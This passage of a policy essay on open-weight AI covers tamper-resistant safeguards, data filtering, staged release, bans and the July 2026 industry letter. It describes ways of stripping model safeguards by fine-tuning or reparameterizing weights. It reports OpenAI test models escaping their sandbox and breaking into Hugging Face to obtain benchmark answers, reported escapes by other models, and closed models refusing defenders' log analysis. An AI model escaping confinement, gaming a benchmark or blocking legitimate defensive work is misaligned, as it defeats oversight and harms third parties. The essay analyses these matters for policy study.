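Unlearning has done no better. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) covers several well-known methods. Some slowed an attacker who chose settings poorly, but none prevented the model from relearning the material once the attacker had tuned the settings. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), three unlearning methods started with recovery scores below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that the model can reproduce everything. After ten passes through the attack data, the scores were between 0.75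 and 1.0.

A safeguard in the weights can't be permanent, but it can be made harder to remove. Its practical value depends on whether the extra difficulty would stop the people it is aimed at.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

One safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They trained one model on the full dataset, and for the others they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

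The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. The strict version discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the collection in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second program in the final phase to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

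The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. A program that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

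The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. They also did not regain the knowledge when fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the rival safeguard. This matters for companies that adapt a model for harmless purposes and could otherwise restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

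Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant paper's abstract with each question. An agent that can search the web might find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model might add little, but experts usually search better than beginners. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had directly tested whether large models with the specialist knowledge also search better than those without it.

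Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material, stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. The team also tried to teach the models false information about biological threats, but found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone.

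Filtering also seems to work better against some kinds of harm than others. In related experiments, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run several thousand. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to get good training data, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. *Distance Is Not Enough* gives this some support, because its attacks were strong when the attacker had the original material the model had been made to forget,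 and much weaker with substitutes. A government laboratory or a well-funded group could still pay for the data, and anyone who succeeded could publish the altered model for everyone else.

### New results and a challenge in 2026

Rathi and Radford made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could train, the largest of which had 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the token-filtered model's poor performance in medicine, compared with about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered model's. The effect grew with model size.

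In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They trained models normally on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered text.

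For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million against filtering alone and 0.15 million against a leading unlearning method. The advantage over filtering alone grew from about threefold for the smallest model to twentyfold for the largest, which is encouraging if the trend continues. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had seen in pretraining. When the researchers extended the attack, the suppressed model was no worse at medical questions than one trained with token filtering. These token counts can't be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models, subjects and definitions of a successful attack differed.

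In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result. It proved that the amount of information left in a model at release can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. In its simplest example, a model multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by a single weight *a*. The correct answer is the input itself, and the error is ½(*a* − 1)². At *a* = 0, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The slope of the error there is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model is then always right.

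Real models are far more complicated, but the same model can still be written with different sets of weights that produce identical answers and learn at different speeds. An attacker can therefore convert a published model into a form that learns faster before fine-tuning it.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on the published *Deep Ignorance* models, with three runs of 293 steps each. The filtered model scored 69.3% on the questions used in the attack after conversion, compared with 58.5% before conversion and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing anything from its training data.

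They describe the earlier resistance as an artefact of how the model was written down, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. On questions that the attack had not used, the filtered model scored 45.3% in its original form and 54.0% after conversion, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. The conversion closed more than half of the gap, and with only three runs the remaining difference is uncertain. They also did not repeat the full 10,000-step attack. Their discussion is more cautious and accepts that filtering can still be useful.

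Filtering is still the most promising safeguard that a developer can put into published weights, but withstanding a given number of fine-tuning steps doesn't guarantee that it will hold. It is best suited to subjects that a general-purpose model can do without. A model that repairs software has to understand how software fails, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive work. The federal review measures hacking risk, where filtering is least proven.

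Few developers appear to use these methods thoroughly. Of the ten model families whose documentation Casper and colleagues read, six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, so a promise to filter means little unless the result is tested. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls safeguards built into open-weight models promising but at an early stage.

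### Whether removable safeguards are pointless

Many people conclude from this evidence that safety requirements for open-weight models would burden honest developers without protecting anyone, because anyone can strip out the safeguards and attackers will use the stripped version. MacCarthy illustrates the danger with a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

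MacCarthy nevertheless rejects the conclusion, because fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of some closed models too. People can also distil a closed model, which means training another model on its answers, without copying its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the refusals of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

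The reply is correct about how easily safeguards can fail, but it leaves out OpenAI's ability to respond afterward. The altered GPT-3.5 Turbo remained on OpenAI's servers, where the company could inspect the training data, test the altered model and delete it. Attackers can disguise their training data to get past the checks, as Hossain and colleagues point out, but they have to stay undetected for as long as they need the model.

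Once weights are published, only one person needs to succeed in removing the safeguards, because that person can share the altered copy with unskilled users, who can keep it indefinitely. The closest equivalent for a model offered only as a service is distillation, which means training another model on its answers, because the developer can't recall that copy either. But the copier first has to collect a large number of answers through the service, which gives the developer a chance to notice, and then pay for the training.

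How much this difference matters depends on the harm. A hacking campaign that needs a model's help for weeks gives a closed developer many chances to detect and stop it. But no developer, open or closed, can take back a single answer that explains a crucial step in making a weapon. A closed developer's ability to correct problems also helps little if it doesn't look for abuse or can't tell an attacker's requests from a security engineer's.

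Safeguards are also useful even when they can be removed, because most companies don't want to remove them. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its customers would rather it refused to help with fraud. No user gains when a model acts outside its instructions, as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did, so a safeguard against that would probably stay in place in most copies.

MacCarthy is therefore right that developers should have to build safeguards into open-weight models, but the same safeguards don't necessarily make an open-weight model as safe as a closed one. Once a model's weights are public, training it to refuse harmful requests offers very little protection against a determined attacker, and filtering its training data offers some. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can keep responding to attacks. If two models have the same dangerous ability, the open-weight one needs stronger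 evidence of safety before release.

### What can replace recall

Published weights cannot be recalled, so the best substitute is to delay publishing them. A staged release can do this if the developer first tries the model with vetted users or on a hosted service, and publishes the weights only after nothing serious has gone wrong. Anthony Barrett recommended this to NTIA in 2024, saying developers should wait until they have enough confidence in how they are managing the risks. NTIA staff also considered having the government require staged release.

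Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3. Graham and Xu report in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the company offered the model only through its own platform from July 16, 2026, and published the weights later that month, as it had promised at launch. That delay is too short to reveal misuse that takes months to organise, and an attacker who knows the publication date can wait for it.

A hosted trial also shows mainly how people use the unmodified model. To learn what they will do once they can modify it, the developer could let early users fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this before an open release would usually leave the training data unrestricted, to observe realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. The developer needs to decide before the trial which results would stop the release, or it will be tempted to publish the weights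 on schedule regardless of what it learns.

Engineers have also proposed forms of release between hosted and open:

- The developer can publish part of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.
- It can tie the model to approved, secure hardware, which many smaller users don't have.
- It can publish the weights in encrypted form and control which inputs the model accepts. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

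None of these is practical for the strongest models yet. They also aren't open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently.

Once a model's weights are public, other companies hold the remaining controls. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model and block new uploads of the same file, but altered copies are harder to find. Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites already struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that tracing the ancestry of every model on a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Developers can put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in a model, but common changes such as compression or fine-tuning can make it undetectable. Removal therefore works well against the original and its obvious copies, which are the ones most people would look for.

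Cloud providers may have more influence, because the largest models are hard to run without them. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so loading them onto 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors would leave almost no memory for running the model. In *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer the model at scale. A cloud company serving a model can check customers' accounts, run filters and stop the service, which restores many of the controls that the developer gave up.

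Developers can set conditions for these providers in their licences. Moonshot requires any company with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before selling Kimi K3 as a cloud service, though companies can use the model internally for free. Moonshot probably wants a share of the revenue, but a similar clause could require providers to install fixes, report misuse or stop serving a model that turns out to be dangerous. Graham and Xu add that such agreements give US officials something to regulate.

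The government could impose conditions directly. In 2025, officials considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to The Week's *AI: China's 'open-weight' models might be the future*. Such rules would cover companies that sell access to a model, but not a person who rents bare servers and loads the weights privately, unless the provider also had to check what its customers were running.

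### Could anyone enforce a ban?

MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail a government safety assessment, including open-weight ones. Tony Peng, a reporter MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop American companies and researchers from using a model while bad actors abroad downloaded it anyway. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies made much the same argument in July 2026, adding that restrictions would weaken American start-ups.

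MacCarthy answers that people would still need to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these. Governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some people ignore the law. On this view, a ban would push dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary users.

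Each side is largely right about a different group of people. Ordinary commercial use would be fairly easy to stop, because American companies have auditors, customers and insurers, and few would build a product on a model that could put them in breach of the law. If the large hosting sites and cloud providers dropped the model, most casual users would switch to something else, and some people who might have misused it on impulse would never find it.

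A determined attacker faces much weaker barriers. They may have downloaded the weights before the ban, or can get them from someone who did, and they can rent servers in another country. MacCarthy concedes that facilities, companies and customers outside US jurisdiction are the real problem, and he hopes to solve it through international cooperation. The comparison with guns is also imperfect, because somebody has to manufacture and transport each gun, whereas copying a file costs almost nothing.

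Child sexual abuse material is the closer comparison, and it supports both sides. Laws against it give websites a clear duty to remove it and allow the police to prosecute. Yet Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic versions of it. NTIA staff noted that these models had well under 10 billion parameters. Models that small don't need a large cloud provider, so controlling cloud services is much less effective against them than against a model the size of Kimi K3.

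A ban, like any other restriction on weights, works best before release. After publication, it would mainly reduce careless and commercial use. Security teams that obey the law would lose the model while attackers kept it, a drawback that the gun comparison obscures. If the model is good at finding software flaws, this could leave defenders worse off than before. NTIA staff also warned that the risks would persist if other countries capable of building such models didn't restrict them too.

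### What an open-weight developer can promise

An open-weight developer can keep these promises:

- to test the weights before uploading them, including versions that it has altered as an attacker might, and to publish the results
- to offer the model only as a hosted service for a stated period, and to give named defenders access during that time
- to withhold the weights if the tests or the hosted trial exceed a limit that it announced beforehand
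- to filter particular subjects out of the training data, and to report how it checked that the filter had worked
- to run account checks, filters and logs on its own hosted service
- to warn users about faults, publish repaired versions and take the faulty version off its own pages
- to write repair and withdrawal duties into its agreements with cloud providers, and to act against those that ignore them

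It cannot keep these:

- to recall the model or delete every copy
- to suspend someone who runs a private copy
- to make every user install a repair or keep a filter switched on
- to detect all serious misuse, or report every incident
- to ensure that the model will go on refusing dangerous requests after other people have fine-tuned it
- to keep the model's abilities below a fixed level as attackers' tools and training methods improve

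## Who gains and who pays under an exemption

An open-weight developer has to do most of its safety work before it uploads the weights, and that work takes time and money. The exemption removes one step, the federal review. On July 24, 2026, eleven days before officials told companies about the exemption, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter defending open-weight models. The letter contains most of the arguments that supporters of the exemption have used since, although the signatories never asked the government to leave their models untested.

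### The July letter

The letter appeared shortly after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, while the Trump administration was considering measures against Chinese models. The original version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft, and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts.

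The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The original developer loses control of the weights, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure.

None of this is a request for exemption from testing. A restriction stops a developer from publishing a model or a customer from using it, whereas a voluntary review at most delays publication. The letter does not mention the federal review, and it describes "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and red-teaming favorably. However, the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and a pre-release test is meant to find dangers before they harm anyone. A company could fairly quote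 that phrase against a compulsory review.

Nvidia published a second letter on July 27, this time about cybersecurity. It objected to "blanket restrictions", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories, and that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. However, Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service, and Meta had launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April. OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days. By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX.

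Of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September, only Anthropic declined to sign the July letter.

OpenAI's signature is poor evidence that it wanted open-weight models left out of the review, because a company can support both openness and evaluation. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But an OpenAI spokesperson had also told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and had called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly.

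### Amodei's reply

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. In a statement on the company's website, chief executive Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks.

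Amodei thinks that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can't easily apply safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the weights. He therefore wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The federal review, by contrast, is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models, however capable.

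He agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected their assumption that wide access must help defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine programme would take years even in the best case.

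Amodei wants rigorous testing to settle such questions, but it can settle them only in part. A test before release can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but whether defenders gain more depends on how quickly hospitals, utilities and software companies adopt the same model.

### What each side sells

Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open or closed models, including Anthropic, but open-weight models give it a wider market. A few large companies run most closed models, and some of them, such as Google and Amazon, also design their own chips. Tom's Hardware points out that the businesses and regional cloud companies that run downloaded models have no chips of their own to use instead of Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in early 2026 that open models already produced one in four tokens.

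In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, another of the original signatories, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) cited the July letter and promised that the site would accept every developer's models and would not require Nvidia's chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to closed models, so they would gain if regulation slowed free alternatives. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal.

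These interests help explain who signed the letter and who didn't, but they don't show who is right. Nvidia would profit from the spread of open weights, and Anthropic from delays to its rivals, whether or not the models involved are dangerous. Some of the companies' positions also have commercial drawbacks for them. Nvidia says Hugging Face will go on supporting competitors' chips, OpenAI gives gpt-oss away, and Amodei wants mandatory tests for Anthropic's own models.

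Nvidia's prominence has tied the cause of open weights to the company's political standing. According to The Straits Times, Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that signed the letter, told Reuters in November that political trouble for Huang could signal a coming crackdown on open weights. In the first week of December, Huang answered questions from Congress about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China, first in a closed session with House members and then at a public Senate hearing. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that his opening statements at the two sessions were largely similar. The remarks it quotes concern export controls and add nothing to the case he made for open weights in July.

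In his opening remarks at the Senate hearing, the chairman, Tim Scott, said that the race to develop AI was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Does review burden small developers most?

Burak Oktenli, the independent researcher who defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner, argued that mandatory testing would favour the largest companies because they can absorb months of legal and compliance costs that small American developers and research groups cannot. Oktenli gave no figures, but if a review cost any developer $1 million in staff time and legal advice, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a $500 million project and 10% to the cost of a $10 million one. A delay would also hurt a start-up more if it had nothing else to sell in the meantime.

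But few small developers would face this burden, because few can afford to train a model good enough at hacking to cross the review's threshold. Meta, which says it makes the most capable American open-weight model, could withstand a month's wait. Amodei's proposal would also leave small developers alone unless they built an unusually capable model.

The argument is stronger for companies that modify someone else's model. A start-up can download a model that is already above the threshold, fine-tune it cheaply for medical records or legal drafting, and publish the result. If every altered version needed its own review, the start-up would face the same process as the company that built the original. Officials could avoid this by reviewing only altered versions that had been made substantially better at hacking than the original.

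An exemption also shifts losses to other people. If a developer publishes a model that is good at breaking into networks, the utilities and hospitals that had no time to prepare suffer most of the damage. They have no say in the decision to publish, and the developer has little financial reason to consider their losses. Nolan says companies trying to catch up with the leaders could gain from an exemption because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles.

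### Could a voluntary review become a licence?

Oktenli also warned that mandatory testing before release would push the government towards licensing, which Executive Order 14409 disclaims. The warning has some basis, since the government had already imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the July letter as an attempt to prevent similar limits on open-weight models, and thought the concern reasonable after the controls on Fable 5.

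Lawmakers also applied pressure. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, members of Congress proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a version of a state bill that would have required independent tests every six months and public reports on the results. The state attorney general could have sued companies that did not comply. Axios reported that OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions.

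But a law could require testing without requiring a licence. It could oblige a developer to submit its model and publish the results, but let the developer decide whether to release it. Under a licence, the developer would need the government's permission. Amodei calls for mandatory tests in his statement but does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. Mark MacCarthy, who opposes the exemption, would ban such models, which comes very close to licensing. Whether a testing rule amounts to licensing therefore depends largely on what happens to models that fail.

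The exemption is also a weak protection against licensing. It does not cover closed models, where the government has already intervened, and officials can withdraw it without changing the executive order. A statute with a published threshold, a fixed deadline for the testers and a right of appeal would restrain the government more reliably, and it could cover both open and closed models. Companies that distrust Congress might still prefer the exemption, because a flawed statute would be much harder to reverse.

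### Prices and dependence on a few companies

The July signatories argue that open weights create competition among AI developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. A business can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for an expensive one only when necessary. It can also keep using its model if a supplier raises prices or closes. CNA reported that business leaders had been complaining about the cost of closed models, and that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir recommended models that customers can run in their own data centres.

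Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 shows how publishing a model's weights changes the market. Meta launched the model in August 2026 with closed weights and sold access only through its own services. DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* lists one tier at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. In return for the low price, Meta could train future models on customers' prompts and the model's replies. The discounts DataNorth AI quotes imply standard prices of $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output.

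In October, Meta published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) names seven companies that offered it as a hosted service, including Groq and Together AI. Any of them can now undercut the others, and a customer can switch suppliers without changing models. A customer that doesn't want Meta to train on its data can run the model itself.

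Closed models can lower prices too. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta priced the closed Muse Spark 1.1 below most comparable models, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, accused other developers of charging very high margins. Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, but a company can withdraw a subsidy, and customers of a closed model then have no copy to run instead.

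Running a large model privately is not cheap either. Meta adapted Muse Spark Open to run on two linked Apple Mac Studio computers, which can each have up to 512 gigabytes of memory. A small business might reasonably prefer to pay a hosting company to run the model.

Open weights can also shift dependence from one company to another. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a market with only a few closed providers would concentrate power and help those companies capture their regulators. The same concern applies to a chipmaker that owns the main website for sharing models, even if it promises to keep the site open.

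All of these benefits come from having the weights available, and a 30-day review would delay them by a month at most. They are good reasons not to ban open-weight models. They would also be reasons not to require testing if the wait would make developers stop publishing weights, but neither the July signatories nor Oktenli supplied evidence that it would.

### Defenders, researchers and the Hugging Face breach

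The best evidence for the security argument comes from an attack by closed models. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit software flaws (OpenAI, 2026). To see the most they could do, the company had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work.

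The test environment had no direct internet connection, and the models could install software packages only through an intermediary program on OpenAI's network. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that program, then moved through the company's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark and broke into its servers to get them. According to Nolan, OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

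Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the target's perspective. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder collected passwords and other credentials there and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the activity.

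The security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened. It first tried closed models, but their providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to a Hugging Face post quoted by Brookings. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the attack data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

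After this experience, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an incident. It added that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Developers of closed models can partly address this by giving vetted defenders versions with fewer refusals. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack, and earlier access would have been more useful. Even then, Hugging Face would have had to send its attack logs and exposed credentials to an outside company, OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack.

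GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse, and an attacker would value it for the same reason. One well-documented success for defenders therefore can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

The episode also supports keeping open-weight models available more than it supports leaving them untested, because Hugging Face could have used a tested copy of GLM-5.2 just as well. But Z.ai had released the model in June, only weeks before the attack, so a month's delay for testing might have left Hugging Face with an older and weaker one. Any review that delays an open-weight model makes defenders wait longer for it. Testers could shorten that wait by starting before the model is finished or by giving defenders early access.

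The July signatories also argued that outsiders can't see when closed models fail. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion, but when it disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Open-weight models can misbehave in similar ways. MacCarthy noted in Tech Policy Press that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into another organisation's systems.

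Researchers also want the weights because they can run experiments on a downloaded model that a closed developer would not permit, and other teams can repeat them on exactly the same model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Most of the work on tamper-resistant safeguards depends on access to weights. So far that work has mainly shown how easily people can remove safeguards. This supports the signatories' claim that openness helps outsiders find weaknesses, but gives less support to their hope that outsiders will also repair them.

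### Publishing weights to avoid a review

The framework covers only closed models, so a company could in principle avoid a review of up to 30 days by publishing a model's weights.

Most closed developers would lose more than they gained by releasing a model's weights to qualify for the exemption. OpenAI or Anthropic would save a month but give up exclusive sales of the model, and such sales are their main source of income. Because the review is voluntary, they could also decline it and keep the weights private, at some political risk. The exemption would be more tempting to a company that earns its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising and Nvidia from chips.

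The exemption probably has more effect on companies that plan to publish their weights anyway. If officials look only at a model's current status, a hosted trial before publication could make the model subject to the review. The exemption would then reward a company that skips the trial and uploads the weights on the first day.

Meta's 2026 releases are a good test of these incentives. MacCarthy cited a break-in at another company by the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to argue that the planned open release of Muse Spark 1.2 needed just as much testing. Nolan adds that the outside tester, Irregular, had misconfigured the evaluation and denied that the model had escaped a sealed environment.

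Meta eventually published the weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that the company released a much smaller open-weight model, with 30 billion parameters, in August, while the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 was still to come. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on October 15. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, says that Meta built the larger model on Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training for use outside the controls on Meta's own services.

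| | Muse Spark 1.2, August | Muse Spark Open, October |
|---|---|---|
| How people get it | Through Meta's services | By downloading the weights or through other companies' services |
| Who can monitor use | Meta | Whoever runs the copy |
| Safeguards | Meta can add controls on its servers | Extra safety training, plus anything the user or host adds |
| Place in the federal review, as reported | Covered if officials consider it state-of-the-art and a security risk | Excluded |

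Mint reported that Muse Spark Open had passed release criteria from Meta's own safety framework, and mentioned no government test. Users, governments and competitors therefore depend on Meta's judgement of its own model. A federal review of the hosted version in August would have helped, but Meta changed the model afterwards, so the testers would have had to repeat part of their work on the published weights.

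This sequence does not look like an attempt to escape review. Meta sold the closed version for about two months before publishing the weights, while a company trying to avoid review would have published them at once. Meta also kept its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed when it launched them three days before the open release. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) describes them as Meta's answer to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. If Meta had cared much about avoiding review, it would have had the most reason to publish those models' weights. One company's choices can't rule out an incentive to publish weights to avoid review, particularly as Meta may not have expected officials to ask for its models.

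The opposite worry among open-weight developers is that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. This probably applies mainly to customers such as banks, which have to justify their choice of supplier to regulators and auditors. A programmer choosing a model for a private project probably won't care about government approval.

Early signs suggest that the lack of a review has not deterred large companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Muse Spark Open's weights through their cloud platforms, Mint reported, and American businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and perform comparably on many tasks. But customers have had little chance since August to choose between reviewed and unreviewed models, and the government has not published a list of the models it has examined. Officials could remove most of the disadvantage by letting open-weight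 developers volunteer for the same review, which would help those that want to reassure customers such as banks without forcing it on those that fear the cost.

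## Chinese models and the reach of a voluntary US scheme

An American developer may accept a voluntary review to protect its federal sales, or to avoid export controls like those that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A developer in Beijing has much less reason to accept one. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, a person familiar with the discussions said the scheme depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a Washington lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models.

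Early reports differed on whether the exemption covers Chinese models, but this makes little practical difference. Moonshot could have ignored an invitation to take part. Accepting would have meant giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and the Chinese government would probably have objected.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking run by Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. It came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites and apps. It scored 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3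 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

Votes of this kind favour pages that look good, and on harder tests the American lead was still large. The Decoder also cited data from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, showing that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. The two most reliable closed models completed UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one.

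Several groups have converted such differences into months by estimating how long ago the leading models were at the same level. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale to do this. The UK AISI estimate in the table comes from *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

| Who measured | What they compared | Average or estimated gap |
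|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the best US models since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
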